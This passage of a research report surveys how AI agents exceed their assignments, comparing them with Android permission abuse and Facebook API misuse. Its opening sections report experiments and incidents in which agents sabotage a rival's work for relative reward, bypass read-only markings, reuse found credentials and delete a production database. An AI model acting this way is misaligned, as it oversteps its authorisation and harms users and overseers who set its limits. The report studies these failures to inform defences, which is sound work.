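The number λ sets how much the reward depends on the comparison with the rival. If λ is 0, the agent receives its own score, and harming the rival gains it nothing. If λ is 1, only the difference between the scores counts. An agent that is failing while its rival succeeds then receives

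50 + (0 − 100) / 2 = 0

If it cancels the rival's work, so that both fail, it receives

50 + (0 − 0) / 2 = 50

The agent has gained 50 points without making any progress on its own release. For values of λ in between, the gain is 50λ.

Kanchi varied three things independently: whether the reward was relative, whether the prompt listed the action against the rival as an option, and whether it stated what that action would achieve. This gives eight combinations, each with 52 episodes per model. The table shows how many episodes had a crossing.

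| Reward | Action against the rival | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own result | Not listed, payoff stated or not | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Own result | Listed, payoff not stated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Listed, payoff stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Relative | Not listed, payoff stated or not | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Relative | Listed, payoff not stated | 6 | 20 | 3 |
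| Relative | Listed, payoff stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

No agent exceeded its assignment when the prompt didn't mention the action that would do so, even though the tools for it were always available. Listing the action in the prompt did not lead any agent to take it. When the reward also depended on how an agent performed relative to others, some agents took the action, though the effect of competition was statistically clear only for Sonnet 4.5. When the prompt also stated the payoff, all three models took the action more often, and Sonnet 4.5 took it in every episode.

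The agents' written reasoning fits this pattern, since they mentioned the reward formula or their standing relative to the rival in 88% of crossings in this environment. Some agents may also have taken the list to mean that the operators approved of the options, much as Opus 4.7 inferred permission from access in Anthropic's incident. The experiment cannot distinguish this from the list simply drawing the agent's attention to the action.

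An earlier, smaller test had two agents handle a queue of security incidents, with only ten episodes per cell. Crossings again increased when the prompt listed the action and stated its effect. Kanchi writes that no model crossed when the prompt omitted the action, but the published counts include one such crossing by GLM-5. Listing the action therefore strongly influences whether models cross, but apparently they can cross without it.

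Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did not cross in any of 100 episodes, but in 20 of those the prompt did not list the action, and hardly any model crossed in that condition. The most informative comparison is the condition with a stated effect in the incident queue, where the newer models crossed in 0 of 20 episodes and Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 crossed in 18 of 20. The difference is large, but each newer model had only ten episodes in this condition, and zero crossings in ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. Opus 5.5 also showed signs of recognizing the test.

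The newer models cited harm or fairness in about 88% of their explanations for declining, and whose work it was in only about 28%. They might still make an unauthorized change that hurts nobody, but Kanchi did not test this.

Some of the other zero rates are weaker evidence because the models often returned empty replies. GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its assignment in the incident queue, but it returned no text in most of its calls, so Kanchi does not treat this as evidence of restraint. GLM-5 returned no text in roughly a third of its calls in two of the conditions where the action was not listed.

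The results also don't show that agents give up a workable honest strategy to harm a rival. Kanchi's simulation showed that an agent playing perfectly could finish its release without touching the rival's, but in 1,247 episodes, the agent that started behind never managed to. Sabotage may have looked to that agent like the only way to earn anything.

Kanchi then tested two defences that blocked the crossings, but an agent could still set its rival back by misreporting the severity of its own incident.

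### What leads agents to overstep

Access to tools makes overstepping possible, but Kanchi's zero results suggest that something else usually has to make the unauthorized action seem relevant. In Kanchi's experiment it was a list of options with their payoffs, and in the drift benchmark it was a field in a tool's reply. In AuthorizationBench it could be an urgent item alongside the assigned task. Obstacles can have the same effect, as when the PocketOS agent went looking for a token after running into a credential mismatch.

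Agents also overstep more often when the boundaries of their task are missing or vague. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overeager Coding Agents* with 76 pairs of prompts for harmless coding tasks. The prompts in each pair differed only in whether they had a section stating what the user consented to. Without that section, the rate of overstepping in Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7 and from 3.9% to 15.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

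Because only one section changed, this is good evidence that stating a boundary reduces overstepping. The size of the effect is much less certain because Qu and colleagues picked the 76 pairs by hand. When they also varied other features of the tasks, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points.

A clear rule may matter more when an agent would otherwise mistake a restriction for a fault. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) gave coding agents a task that required editing a file marked read-only. The agents bypassed the marking in 87% to 94% of runs. They tended to treat the error as something to repair, a plausible reading if nobody has explained why the file is locked. When the project's written instructions prohibited changes to such files, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing the marking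 entirely. Kimi K3 still bypassed it in 13 of 100 runs, including one in which it acknowledged the rule and concluded, "I need to work around it."

The harness also affects how often agents overstep, though the size of the effect varies between experiments. In Qu and colleagues' main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in the OpenHands harness and 27.7% in Claude Code. They attribute this to OpenHands asking before it continues. But in AuthorizationBench, agents in OpenHands overstepped almost as often as those in the other two harnesses (18.1% against 19.6% and 19.7%). The settings and tasks probably matter more than which harness is used.

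Neither greater ability nor more reasoning reliably stopped agents from overstepping, so it differs from a failure of skill, which developers could expect to shrink as models improve. The newer Claude models' refusals suggest that training can change the behaviour, but they come from a test in which overstepping would obviously hurt someone.

### How far simulated tasks can be trusted

Most of these experiments take place in artificial environments, and an agent that notices this may behave differently. Lim and Neo tried to reduce this problem by starting from 100 public records of real coding sessions. They cut each record off partway through and had another model continue it, playing the user and the computer. With three models and three situations, this produced 900 tests.

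A judge model then compared a sample of the continuations with other real sessions and picked the continuation as more realistic 42% of the time. It picked the original sessions 43% of the time and tests invented from scratch 29% of the time. Agents voiced suspicion that the setting was artificial in only five of the 900 tests, though they might have suspected it in others without writing it down.

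In these more realistic tests, overstepping was mild on average. On a scale from 1 to 10, the three models scored between 1.4 and 1.5, and about seven in ten runs received the lowest score. But the situation made an enormous difference:

| Situation | Runs with the behaviour |
|---|---|
| A colleague's login is available when the agent's own fails | 1–6% |
| The user only asks questions, and the agent changes files anyway | 6–31% |
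| The task requires editing a read-only file | 87–94% |

The low figure for the colleague's login is only partly reassuring, because in some runs the agent never came across the login. Each of the three models was the worst in one of the situations, so testing only one situation would have given a misleading ranking.

With rates this variable, an overall percentage depends mostly on which situations the test designers include and what they count. *SNARE* (2026) reports unauthorized actions in 19.51% of 10,000 runs on harmless coding tasks. This is close to AuthorizationBench's 19.2%, but probably by coincidence, since the tasks and scoring rules differ. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), coding agents created files that nobody had requested in up to 79% of runs on one type of task, but the rate at which they changed a program's public interfaces without permission was almost always below 5%.

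Comparisons within an experiment are more dependable, especially when only one condition changes, as with Kanchi's list of options and Qu and colleagues' statement of consent. These comparisons are good evidence of what can influence an agent, though the size of the influence may be quite different in a real company.

Short tests also don't show what happens over a long job. AuthorizationBench stops each run after 35 turns, and Lim and Neo allowed at most three exchanges after the cut. The Mythos 5 run on PyPI was far longer, and when Anthropic reran it, reminders of the limits soon became less effective.

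## Mobile apps that abused permissions they were granted

Long before anyone used AI agents, smartphone apps had permissions that allowed more than users intended. Someone who lets a weather app read the phone's location wants a local forecast, but the same permission lets the app record that person's movements all day. P is everything the app's permissions allow, and D is what the user had in mind when granting them. Researchers have measured the gap between P and D on Android, Google's phone operating system, and Google has tried several ways to narrow it.

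### How Android permissions work

Android runs every app in its own sandbox, so by default an app can reach only its own files. To use the camera, the contacts or the text messages, it needs a permission. The developer lists the permissions in a file that comes with the app, the user approves them, and the operating system checks for the right one whenever the app requests a protected resource. The checking code is meant to be a reference monitor, a deterministic check that every action must pass before it runs. It fell short in Android 2.2, the version that *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) examined, because the checks were scattered through the system's code and protection depended on Google's engineers having put one everywhere it was needed.

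Android 2.2 had 134 permissions at three levels. Normal permissions covered actions that could annoy the user, such as changing the wallpaper. Dangerous ones covered actions that could cost money or reveal private information, such as sending text messages. The most powerful permissions, such as permission to delete other apps, were in practice available only to software that came with the phone.

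Early versions of Android showed users the full list of permissions an app requested when they installed it, and users could only accept all of them or cancel. Later versions ask about a sensitive permission when the app first needs it. *50 Ways to Leak Your Data* (Reardon, Feal and colleagues, 2019) reports that the enforcement behind these prompts stayed largely the same, and that Android did not judge whether an app needed what it requested. Any outside code that a developer builds into the app, for example to show advertisements, also gets every permission the user has given the app.

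App stores provide a second safeguard by reviewing apps. *Android Security Permissions* (2012) describes Google's early checks as rudimentary. When an app turned out to be malicious, Google removed it from the store and could also delete it from customers' phones. Google now requires developers to justify many sensitive permissions before it publishes their apps.

A reviewer can check an app by reading its code (static analysis) or by running it (dynamic analysis). Static analysis reveals things the app might do, including some it never does in practice. Dynamic analysis reveals only real behaviour, but misses whatever the test doesn't trigger. Static analysis also misses code that an app loads only while running, and about 30% of apps load some of their code this way.

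### Getting around a permission and misusing one

Reardon and colleagues ran more than 88,000 apps from the US Google Play store, recorded what each one sent over the network, and looked for locations and identifying numbers that the app had no permission to read. They then worked out how the responsible code had obtained the data and searched all the apps for the same code.

| Data obtained without permission | Apps caught obtaining it | Apps with code that could |
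|---|---|---|
| The phone's network hardware address, which identifies the phone | 42 | 12,408 |
| The phone's IMEI, a permanent identifying number | 13 | 159 |
| The Wi-Fi router's address, which can reveal the phone's location | 5 | 5 |

The apps obtained both kinds of hardware address through side channels, which are routes to data that the permission check doesn't cover. They obtained the IMEI through a covert channel, in which an app with permission passes data to an app without it. When an app could read the IMEI, code libraries from two Chinese companies, Baidu and Salmonads, saved it on the phone's memory card so that other apps could read it there.

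Google paid Reardon and colleagues a bounty for their findings. The side channels count as isolation breaks because the apps exploited gaps in the access controls to get data outside P. The covert channel is harder to classify. The first app had permission to read the IMEI and both apps could use the memory card, so each step was permitted. Only the combination of steps gave the second app the IMEI despite the user's refusal, and a check on individual calls would not detect that.

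Some malware abuses Android's accessibility service, which Google built for people who cannot use a phone in the usual way. The service lets a screen reader, for instance, read out the text in any app. *DVa* (Xu, Yao et al., 2024) describes it as an exception to the isolation between apps. When something changes on the screen, Android sends the service a description of it, and the service can press buttons and enter text as the user would. Malware with this permission can therefore open a banking app and order a transfer. The service works as built, but the transfer is an unassigned action because the user never asked for it.

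*Accessileaks* found that turning on Android's accessibility service exposed 72% of the top finance apps and 80% of the top social media apps to eavesdropping, including on passwords. *Kindness is a Risky Business* lists as one of the service's basic design flaws that apps can use it for any purpose.

Xu and colleagues analysed 9,850 malware samples from August to December 2022 that requested the accessibility permission. Advanced malware of this kind downloads its attack code only after finding a targeted app on the phone. To trigger the attacks, Xu and colleagues made it look as though about 37,000 popular apps were installed. They identified 215 targeted apps, and banking apps were the most common target. They also found that 92% of the malware used the permission to stop users from withdrawing it.

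### Whether permissions informed anyone

Android relied mainly on users to refuse permissions that an app might misuse. That could work only if developers requested no more than they needed and users read and understood the requests.

In 2011, Felt and colleagues tested whether developers requested more permissions than their apps needed, using a program that compared the permissions an app requested with those its code could use. About a third of 940 apps requested too many. Among the apps that the program could analyse fully, 56% of those with unnecessary permissions had just one, and 94% had four or fewer. A manual check of 40 apps showed that 3 of the 42 permissions the program had flagged as unnecessary were needed.

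Many of the errors came from confusion. Google's documentation listed the required permissions for only 78 functions, but Felt and colleagues found 1,259 that required a permission. Of the apps that requested the camera permission unnecessarily, 81% only asked the phone's own camera app to take a picture, which requires no permission.

This test finds permissions that an app's code cannot use, so it measures only part of the gap between P and D. A weather app that tracks its user all day would pass, because it uses the location permission.

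*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) examined whether users notice and understand permissions, using an online survey of 308 people and a laboratory study of 25. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions when they last installed an app. In the laboratory, 4 of 24 participants looked at the permissions while installing an app, and 10 did not know that the permissions list existed. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed.

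Some of those who ignored the list had read it before. One participant had stopped worrying about the location permission because so many apps requested it. Still, 20% of the laboratory participants could describe cancelling an installation because of permissions. Felt and colleagues therefore considered the system neither a complete failure nor a success, and suggested that attentive users could warn others in reviews.

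Runtime prompts are a limited solution to this. They show the user one request at a time while the app is in use, but apps often use permissions when the user can't see that they are running. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, gave 36 people modified phones for a week and recorded each time an app used a permission. The phones logged 27 million requests, more than 100,000 per person per day. In 75% of cases, the user had no visible sign that the app was running, and in 60% the screen was off.

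The phones also took occasional screenshots when an app used one of 12 sensitive permissions. At the end of the week, participants looked at the screenshots and said whether they would have blocked each request. They would have blocked 149 of 423 requests (35%), and 30 of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one. For 53% of the unwanted requests, they thought the app didn't need the data for what it was doing.

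These participants had chosen to install the apps whose requests they judged and had already accepted the permissions, so the 35% is a rough measure of how often P exceeded D in ordinary use. The figure covers only the 12 sensitive permissions and comes from a small group recruited through Craigslist. People might also block fewer requests if blocking stopped an app from working.

Asking users about every request would be unworkable, since apps used those 12 permissions 213 times an hour for the average participant. But if the system asks only the first time, a user who approves a location request while looking at a map also approves requests that the app makes at night with the screen off. Wijesekera and colleagues concluded that the system should learn which requests are likely to surprise the user and ask only about those.

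### Permission re-delegation

An app that lacks a permission may still be able to benefit from one granted to another app. In *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011), Felt, Wang and colleagues examined apps that perform a privileged task for another app without the user's involvement. This is a form of the confused deputy problem. The deputy is the app that performs the task, and it has a permission that the requesting app lacks.

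Of 872 Android apps, 320 (37%) held permissions and also had a component that other apps could call. This put them at risk but didn't necessarily make them vulnerable. Felt and colleagues looked for workable attacks on the 16 apps that came with the system and found 15 flaws in five of them. For example, the Settings app would turn Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or location tracking on or off for any app that sent it the right message. Google's Android team confirmed and fixed several of the flaws.

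Felt and colleagues also built a defence into Android. Let K_t(x) be the set of permissions that app x holds at time t. When a requester r sends a message to a deputy d, the system reduces the deputy's permissions to those that both apps hold:

K_t(d) = K_{t−1}(d) ∩ K_{t−1}(r)

If Settings has permission to switch Wi-Fi on or off but the requesting app doesn't, Settings loses that permission while it handles the request. The requesting app's own permissions don't change. To avoid disrupting the user's work, the system normally starts a separate copy of the deputy for the request. The defence stopped all the attacks that Felt and colleagues had found, but some legitimate apps would have needed extra permissions to keep using their deputies.

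The rule resembles one David C relays for language models, under which a model's privileges would drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. However, Felt and colleagues made an exception that would be dangerous for agents. An app keeps its permissions when it receives a reply to its own request, because many apps would otherwise stop working. They accepted the risk because attacks through replies were uncommon. For agents, replies include tool results, which are a common route for prompt injection.

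### What Google Play did next

Google has since shifted much of the decision from users to its own reviewers. Under Google's *Preview* (2026) of its permissions policy, with listed exceptions, an app may request access to text messages only if the user has made it the default messaging app or assistant, and to call logs only if it is the default phone app or assistant. The app may use the data only for its main purpose, never for advertising, and must stop using it when the app is no longer the default. It is harder for developers to fake an app's default status than to misstate its purpose.

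The preview also announces rules, scheduled to take effect on 28 October 2026, that narrow access further for apps built for Android 17 or later. An app that needs only a few contacts must let the user select them in a system menu instead of requesting the whole address book. An app that needs a precise location only for occasional user actions must use a button that the user presses each time. Both rules bring P close to D, because the user's choice also determines what the app receives.

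The accessibility service was harder to restrict because many ordinary apps depended on it. In 2017, Google planned to remove apps whose developers did not explain within 30 days how their use of the service helped people with disabilities. It paused the plan after hearing about other legitimate uses, as Ramel (2017) reported in *Google Reconsidering Accessibilty Crackdown for Android Apps*.

In November 2021, Google began requiring some developers to submit a declaration before their apps could use Android's accessibility service. Under Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API*, developers may label an app an accessibility tool only if its main purpose is to help people with disabilities. Other apps, such as password managers, may use the service if Google approves. Their developers must state why they need it, list any personal data they collect, and submit a video showing how the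 app informs users and obtains their consent.

The declarations did not end the abuse. Xu and colleagues collected their samples at least nine months after the requirement began, and Malwarebytes' *Google cracks down on Android apps abusing accessibility* (2026) reports that more malware now uses the service. Neither finding shows how well Google Play's review works, because people can also install apps from outside the store. However, Xu and colleagues note that such malware has entered the store and downloads code while running to avoid the store's checks.

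Google has since blocked apps that aren't accessibility tools from using the accessibility service in Android 17, but only for users who turn on Advanced Protection Mode, according to Malwarebytes. The block affects password managers as well as banking malware. Huang, Backes and Bugiel (2021), in *A11y and Privacy don't have to be mutually exclusive*, had studied 95 apps that used the service and designed a less drastic version, which controls where the data can go instead of allowing or denying all access. Xu and colleagues later found that malware could still evade a leading defence that restricted data flows.

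Google's current policy prohibits apps that can "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions" from using the accessibility service. Google's *Preview* (2025) presents this as a clarification of existing rules, effective from 28 January 2026. It explains that such apps could change settings without permission, get around privacy controls or act without the user's knowledge. The policy still allows automation that follows a fixed script written by a person, such as a rule to do Y whenever X happens.

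The ban covers only one route, however. An assistant that the user has made the default may still request access to text messages and call logs, subject to Google's approval, even if it runs on a language model. Verified accessibility tools are also exempt and may act autonomously to help people with disabilities. These users may benefit most from an agent that can operate any app, so the exemption makes sense. But it depends on the app's purpose, and an agent built for a good purpose can still follow malicious instructions planted on the screen.

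### What carries over to agents

The user studies apply fairly directly to agents. Someone who approves mailbox access while asking for a summary has probably not thought about the agent deleting emails, just as the person looking at a map has not thought about being tracked at night. Users are also likely to become habituated to approval prompts, since an agent may make hundreds of calls in one job.

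Android's contact menu suggests a better approach for some tasks. If a user selects three files for an agent to edit, the harness can give it access to only those files. This doesn't work when the agent has to find the right files itself, which is often why people use an agent.

Store review carries over to agents much less well. It relies on the app continuing to run the code that was reviewed, and Google's *Device and Network Abuse* policy supports this by prohibiting apps from updating themselves outside the store. Reviewers can examine an agent's harness and list of tools in the same way, but the model chooses its actions at run time, partly in response to text written after the review. A list of what an agent with a shell command could do would be about as long as P. Test runs may miss what the agent would do outside the test environment. Xu and colleagues faced the same difficulty with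 malware that attacked only when it found the right banking app.

Purpose declarations are also harder to apply to agents than to apps. A messaging app has the same main purpose for years, so Google can compare its permissions with that purpose once and check again when it changes. An agent's assignment may change several times a day, and each change would require a new declaration and a check of the agent's calls against it. An agent with one narrow job and a few tools, such as one that looks up orders and issues small refunds, is more like an app, and a reviewer could reasonably decide in advance what it needs. Even then, the reviewer could not tell from the code which customers the agent would refund.

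## Public APIs used as documented to cause harm

Phone apps get much of their data from the operating system on the user's device. Companies also let outside software read data and take actions on their servers, where permitted requests have done harm on a much larger scale.

### What an API checks

An application programming interface (API) is a documented set of requests that one program can send to another. Each kind of request goes to its own address, called an endpoint. To reach private data, a program usually must send an access token, a string of characters that shows whose permission the program is using. The token's scopes list the kinds of data the program can access and the actions it can take.

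Suppose a user lets a party-planning app read their online address book, and the app receives a token with the scope "read contacts". When the app sends a request, the server checks that the request is well formed, the token is valid and its scope covers the request. The app may then suggest guests, or its developer may sell the list to an advertiser. The requests are identical in both cases, and the sale happens on the developer's computers, where the API's owner cannot observe it.

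The token and its scopes therefore set P. D depends on what the user agreed to and on the provider's terms of use, and tokens don't contain either of these. The credential the PocketOS agent found was this kind of access token.

### Cambridge Analytica

Facebook launched its Graph API in April 2010. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) explains that when someone installed an app, the API let the developer collect data about that person and all their Facebook friends. By default, this included the friends' birthdays, home towns, photos and the public pages they had liked. Friends could opt out, but the setting was on a page about apps, which people who didn't use apps had no reason to open. Very few users changed the setting.

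Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm, wanted Facebook data to profile American voters. Researchers at the University of Cambridge had found that Facebook likes could predict a person's scores on a standard personality scale. *Opinion of the Commission*, written by Commissioner Phillips for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), describes how the firm obtained the data.

Aleksandr Kogan, a lecturer at the university, already had a research app registered with Facebook. In April 2014, Facebook announced a new version of the API that would not release friends' data. New apps had to use it, but existing apps could keep using the old version for another year. Kogan founded a company in May, signed an agreement with Cambridge Analytica's affiliate in June and converted the research app, which still had access to friends' data, to collect data for the project.

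A survey company then recruited Americans to answer questions and connect their Facebook profiles for a few dollars each. Half of them initially refused to connect their profiles, so the app added a promise not to download names or other identifying information, but it still collected their Facebook user IDs. Kogan used the survey answers and likes to train an algorithm that predicted personality from likes alone. The algorithm could score friends who had never seen the survey, generally if they had liked at least ten pages. The partners then matched the scores with voter records.

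According to the FTC, the app collected data from 250,000 to 270,000 users and 50 to 65 million of their friends. Each installation added roughly 185 to 260 people on average. Schroepfer (2018), in *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook*, gives the better-known figure of 87 million people, which is an upper bound. TechRadar's *Cambridge Analytica may actually have data on 87 million users, says Facebook* quotes Facebook as saying that it did not know precisely what data the app had shared and had used "as expansive a methodology as possible".

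Facebook's servers released friends' data to an app that was allowed to request it under the rules in force, so no access control failed. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica broke other rules. They deceived the people who took the survey, and Facebook's policies restricted the sale and transfer of user data and required developers to request only the data their app needed.

An internal Facebook document from 2013 gave the friends' lack of consent as a reason for closing the endpoint, stating that users should not be able to "act as a proxy" for access to their friends' information. A Facebook user had no more authority over a friend's likes than the Tymshare user had over the billing file, but the API treated the user's consent as enough for all their friends.

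After press reports in December 2015, Facebook demanded that everyone involved delete the data. Kogan and the affiliate certified that they had done so, but the FTC found that other people or companies still held the data or models based on it. The US stock market regulator, the SEC (2019), alleged that Facebook had known about the sale since December 2015 but kept describing such misuse to investors as hypothetical until March 2018.

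In July 2019, the FTC charged Cambridge Analytica with deceiving users. The bankrupt company never responded, so the FTC accepted the alleged facts. Kogan and Alexander Nix, the firm's former chief executive, settled and agreed to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. The same month, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated an earlier FTC order by misleading users about their control over their data. The FTC based these cases on false statements and broken privacy commitments, so it did not need to show that anyone had broken into a computer.

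### Finding people by phone number

Facebook also let users find acquaintances by phone number in several ways. A user could type a number into the search box, or upload an address book through a contact importer that returned the matching accounts. Searching by number helps where many people share a name or where names take a long time to type. In Bangladesh, according to Schroepfer, 7% of all searches were by phone number or email address.

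Scrapers, programs that collect data in bulk, submitted long lists of numbers to these features and recorded which accounts they returned. Each match linked a phone number to a name and a public profile. Facebook disabled the search feature in April 2018, when Schroepfer wrote that most people on Facebook could have had their public profile scraped this way. But the contact importers still allowed much the same lookup, and scrapers used them until Facebook changed the importers in 2019. In April 2021, about 533 million of the resulting records appeared online for anyone to download.

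Ireland's Data Protection Commission describes its response in *Inquiry concerning Meta Dataset* (2022). It examined Facebook's search feature and the contact importers in Messenger and Instagram, covering the period from May 2018, when the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) took effect, to September 2019. The regulator found that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had violated the duty to protect data by design and by default, which requires companies to build protection into their products and to expose no more personal data by default than the purpose requires. It fined Meta €265 million and ordered it to change how it handled the data.

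The regulator could therefore hold Meta responsible for a feature that worked as built. In a separate case, the Data Protection Commission fined Meta €251 million for a breach caused by vulnerabilities in Facebook's software. The similar fines show that a company cannot count on lighter treatment just because nobody exploited a bug, though they don't mean that the two cases were equally serious.

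### Harm from many normal requests

In both Facebook cases, the harm came from the total.

| Case | A single request | The total |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | An app reads the likes of a user's friend | Personality scores for millions of voters |
| Contact importers | Someone checks whether a phone number has an account | A directory of about 533 million people |

In September 2013, Facebook audited a set of apps and found that they had made hundreds of millions of requests in 30 days. One app had made more than 450 million. That was about 33 for each of its monthly users, or roughly one per user per day, so any one user's traffic might have looked unremarkable. "We are giving out a lot here for no obvious reason," a Facebook employee commented. A month later, senior managers noted that developers were making more than 800 billion API calls a month and widely misusing the permissions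 for friends' data.

In 2023, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, added a category for a closely related problem, "Unrestricted Access to Sensitive Business Flows". Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks* (2023) quotes the release notes that introduced it. A business flow is a series of steps a customer takes, for example to buy a product or reserve a table. It is sensitive if excessive use can hurt the business or its customers. OWASP's *API6:2023 Unrestricted Access to Sensitive Business Flows* (2023) gives the example of someone who buys the entire stock of a popular product and resells it at a higher price. OWASP rates such abuse as widespread and easy to carry out, and generally expects no technical damage from it.

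SecureLayer7's *Understanding OWASP API 06:2023 Unrestricted Access to Sensitive Business Flows* describes a ride-sharing company that gives customers credit for each friend they invite. If the credit is $10, a script that registers 1,000 fake accounts with one customer's referral code earns that customer $10,000 in credit, and the company gains no new customers. Each registration follows the intended steps and looks like one from a real new customer.

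A patch cannot fix the misuse of a sign-up function, because the function has to keep accepting strangers. The acceptable amount of use also varies between services. ThreatX's *Unrestricted Access to Sensitive Business Flows* quotes OWASP's observation that one social network may regard posts created by a script as spam while another encourages them.

### Van Buren v. United States

In 2021, the US Supreme Court considered whether a person commits a computer crime by misusing information they have permission to access. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had a valid login for a licence plate database, which department policy allowed him to search only for police work. He looked up a plate in return for about $5,000 from an acquaintance who was secretly cooperating with the FBI.

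The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by exceeding authorized access, which it defines as using authorized access to obtain or alter information that one is "not entitled so to obtain or alter". The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that Van Buren had not exceeded his authorized access. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, read the word "so" as referring to the computer access. On this reading, the law covers people who enter files or databases that are off limits to them, but not people who have a bad reason for retrieving something they can already access. Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". She warned that the government's broader reading could make a criminal of any employee who read the news on a work computer against company policy.

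Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito, replied that what people are entitled to do usually depends on the circumstances. A valet may take a customer's car to park it but not for a joyride. Van Buren likewise was entitled to the licence plate record only for police work, and he was not doing any. Thomas did not think the statute should be read narrowly just because a broad reading might affect many people, since federal law already criminalizes a great deal of common conduct.

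Broadly, the majority drew the boundary of this crime at P and the dissent drew it at D. The match is imperfect because the majority left open whether only technical barriers can limit authorized access, or whether contracts and policies can too. A written rule against opening a certain database might therefore still matter even if the software allows it.

Thomas's valet example is closer to how people ordinarily judge a breach of trust. But the majority's rule seems better suited to criminal law, because the limits of D are often set out in policies that few people read and that an employer can change at any time.

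Under the majority's rule, a developer who collects data that a token covers and later sells it probably doesn't commit this offence. Other laws, such as those on fraud and data protection, may still apply, and the provider can close the developer's account or sue for breach of contract. In hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn, a federal appeals court held in 2022 that hiQ had probably not violated the computer crime statute by scraping public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year, a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. Such contracts mainly protect the platform, because the people whose profiles are scraped normally have no agreement with the scraper that they could enforce.

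### What the remedies could detect

Removing endpoints works without detecting misuse, because it shrinks P for honest and dishonest developers alike. Facebook closed friends' data to most apps on 30 April 2015, about 20 months after deciding to do so, but privately let more than two dozen developers keep access, some until June 2018. In April 2018, it also removed apps' access to event guest lists and group member lists. Removal cannot recover data that has already left, and it fails if another feature provides the same information, as the contact importers did after Facebook disabled phone number search. OpenAI's agents found a similar substitute for their first message board.

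Removal also takes a useful feature away from honest users, so redesign may be better. If a contact importer had matched two people only when each had the other's number, bulk lookups would have been nearly useless to strangers, but users would also have found fewer old friends.

**Purpose review** means having someone compare the data an app requests with what the app is supposed to do, as in app store review. For years, according to the Department of Justice, Facebook generally did not screen apps before granting them access. Developers ticked a box to accept its policies, and an automated tool checked that each app had a working link to a privacy policy, but nobody checked what the policy said. A reviewer might well have questioned a personality survey's request for the birthdays of its users' friends.

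Facebook began requiring approval for some permissions in 2014 and tightened the process in 2018. A reviewer still has to rely on the developer's description of how the data will be used, and the purpose can change after approval. Kogan's app began as a research tool. One of the 2018 changes limits access that is no longer needed, since a developer can no longer request a person's data if that person appears not to have used the app for three months. Purpose review would not have stopped the phone number scrapers, who used a feature that Facebook offered to ordinary users.

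**Rate limits** cap the number of requests from one account, token or network address in a given period. They detect volume but not purpose, and only volume that the system attributes to the same source. If someone wants to check N phone numbers using k accounts, each limited to L numbers a day, the number of days required is

t = N / (kL)

Suppose each account can check 1,000 phone numbers a day, enough for a large address book. Checking a billion numbers would take one account more than 2,700 years, but 5,000 accounts could do it in 200 days. A lower limit would slow the scraper but also block more honest users. In the Cambridge Analytica case, a limit on requests per user might have had little effect, because the app needed to collect data on each participant's friends only once.

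Audits can reveal totals that checks on single requests would not show, as Facebook's own audit did in 2013. But the company had no organized way to track the data it had released. When it investigated misuse in 2018, it could not determine where most of the data had gone or how developers had used it.

The 2012 FTC order had also required regular assessments by an outside professional. The government alleged that Facebook did not tell the assessor that how severely it punished a developer's violations depended on how much money the developer brought in, and that none of the assessments mentioned this practice. Facebook settled, so no court tested these allegations at trial. The law firm Hunton reports that the 2019 order requires assessors to gather facts independently instead of relying mainly on what Facebook's managers assert. The order also requires Facebook to cut off developers who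 cannot justify their need for specific user data. These requirements give auditors better evidence about Facebook's controls, but auditors still may not learn what happens on a developer's own servers.

### Agents as users of APIs

Many agent tools call APIs, often with the user's token. A user who connects an agent to a mailbox also gives it access to emails from everyone who has written to that user. Those people did not agree to this, just as the Facebook friends had not agreed to share their data. The token may also keep working after the task it was meant for is finished, as the access of Kogan's research app did.

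Agents can also cause the kind of trouble OWASP describes without a dishonest developer. Mythos 5 signed up for an email address to use for its PyPI upload. The email provider had no reason to treat the sign-up as unusual, but the test's operators had not intended the agent to contact the provider at all.

Rate limits, contracts and fines are likely to work less well on agents. Scrapers needed a huge number of requests, which Facebook could count, but the PocketOS agent deleted a production database with a single request, which a rate limit cannot prevent. Contracts and fines affect agents only indirectly, because an agent has no money or business to lose. They can give the people who build and operate agents a reason to be careful, but the agent may still do something that none of them wanted.

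An agent's operator has information that Facebook lacked. Facebook could log an app's requests but could not track the data once it reached the developer's computers. The operator's harness holds the user's instruction, every call the agent makes and every result, so the operator can often see what the agent did with the data it obtained. The service that receives the call has much less information. Railway's server received only a valid token and a well-formed request to delete a volume, while the harness also held the agent's assignment, which did not call for deleting anything.

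## How agent permission systems decide, and what they stop

Before a tool call runs, a permission system decides whether to allow it. The main designs differ in how much of the harness's information they use.

| Design | What it has to go on | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The file or network address that running code tries to reach | The task, and anything done through tools outside the sandbox |
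| Role-based credential | The scope of the key and the kind of request | The task, and the person who asked for it |
| Tool allowlist | The tool's name and the form of its arguments | Whether the values suit the task |
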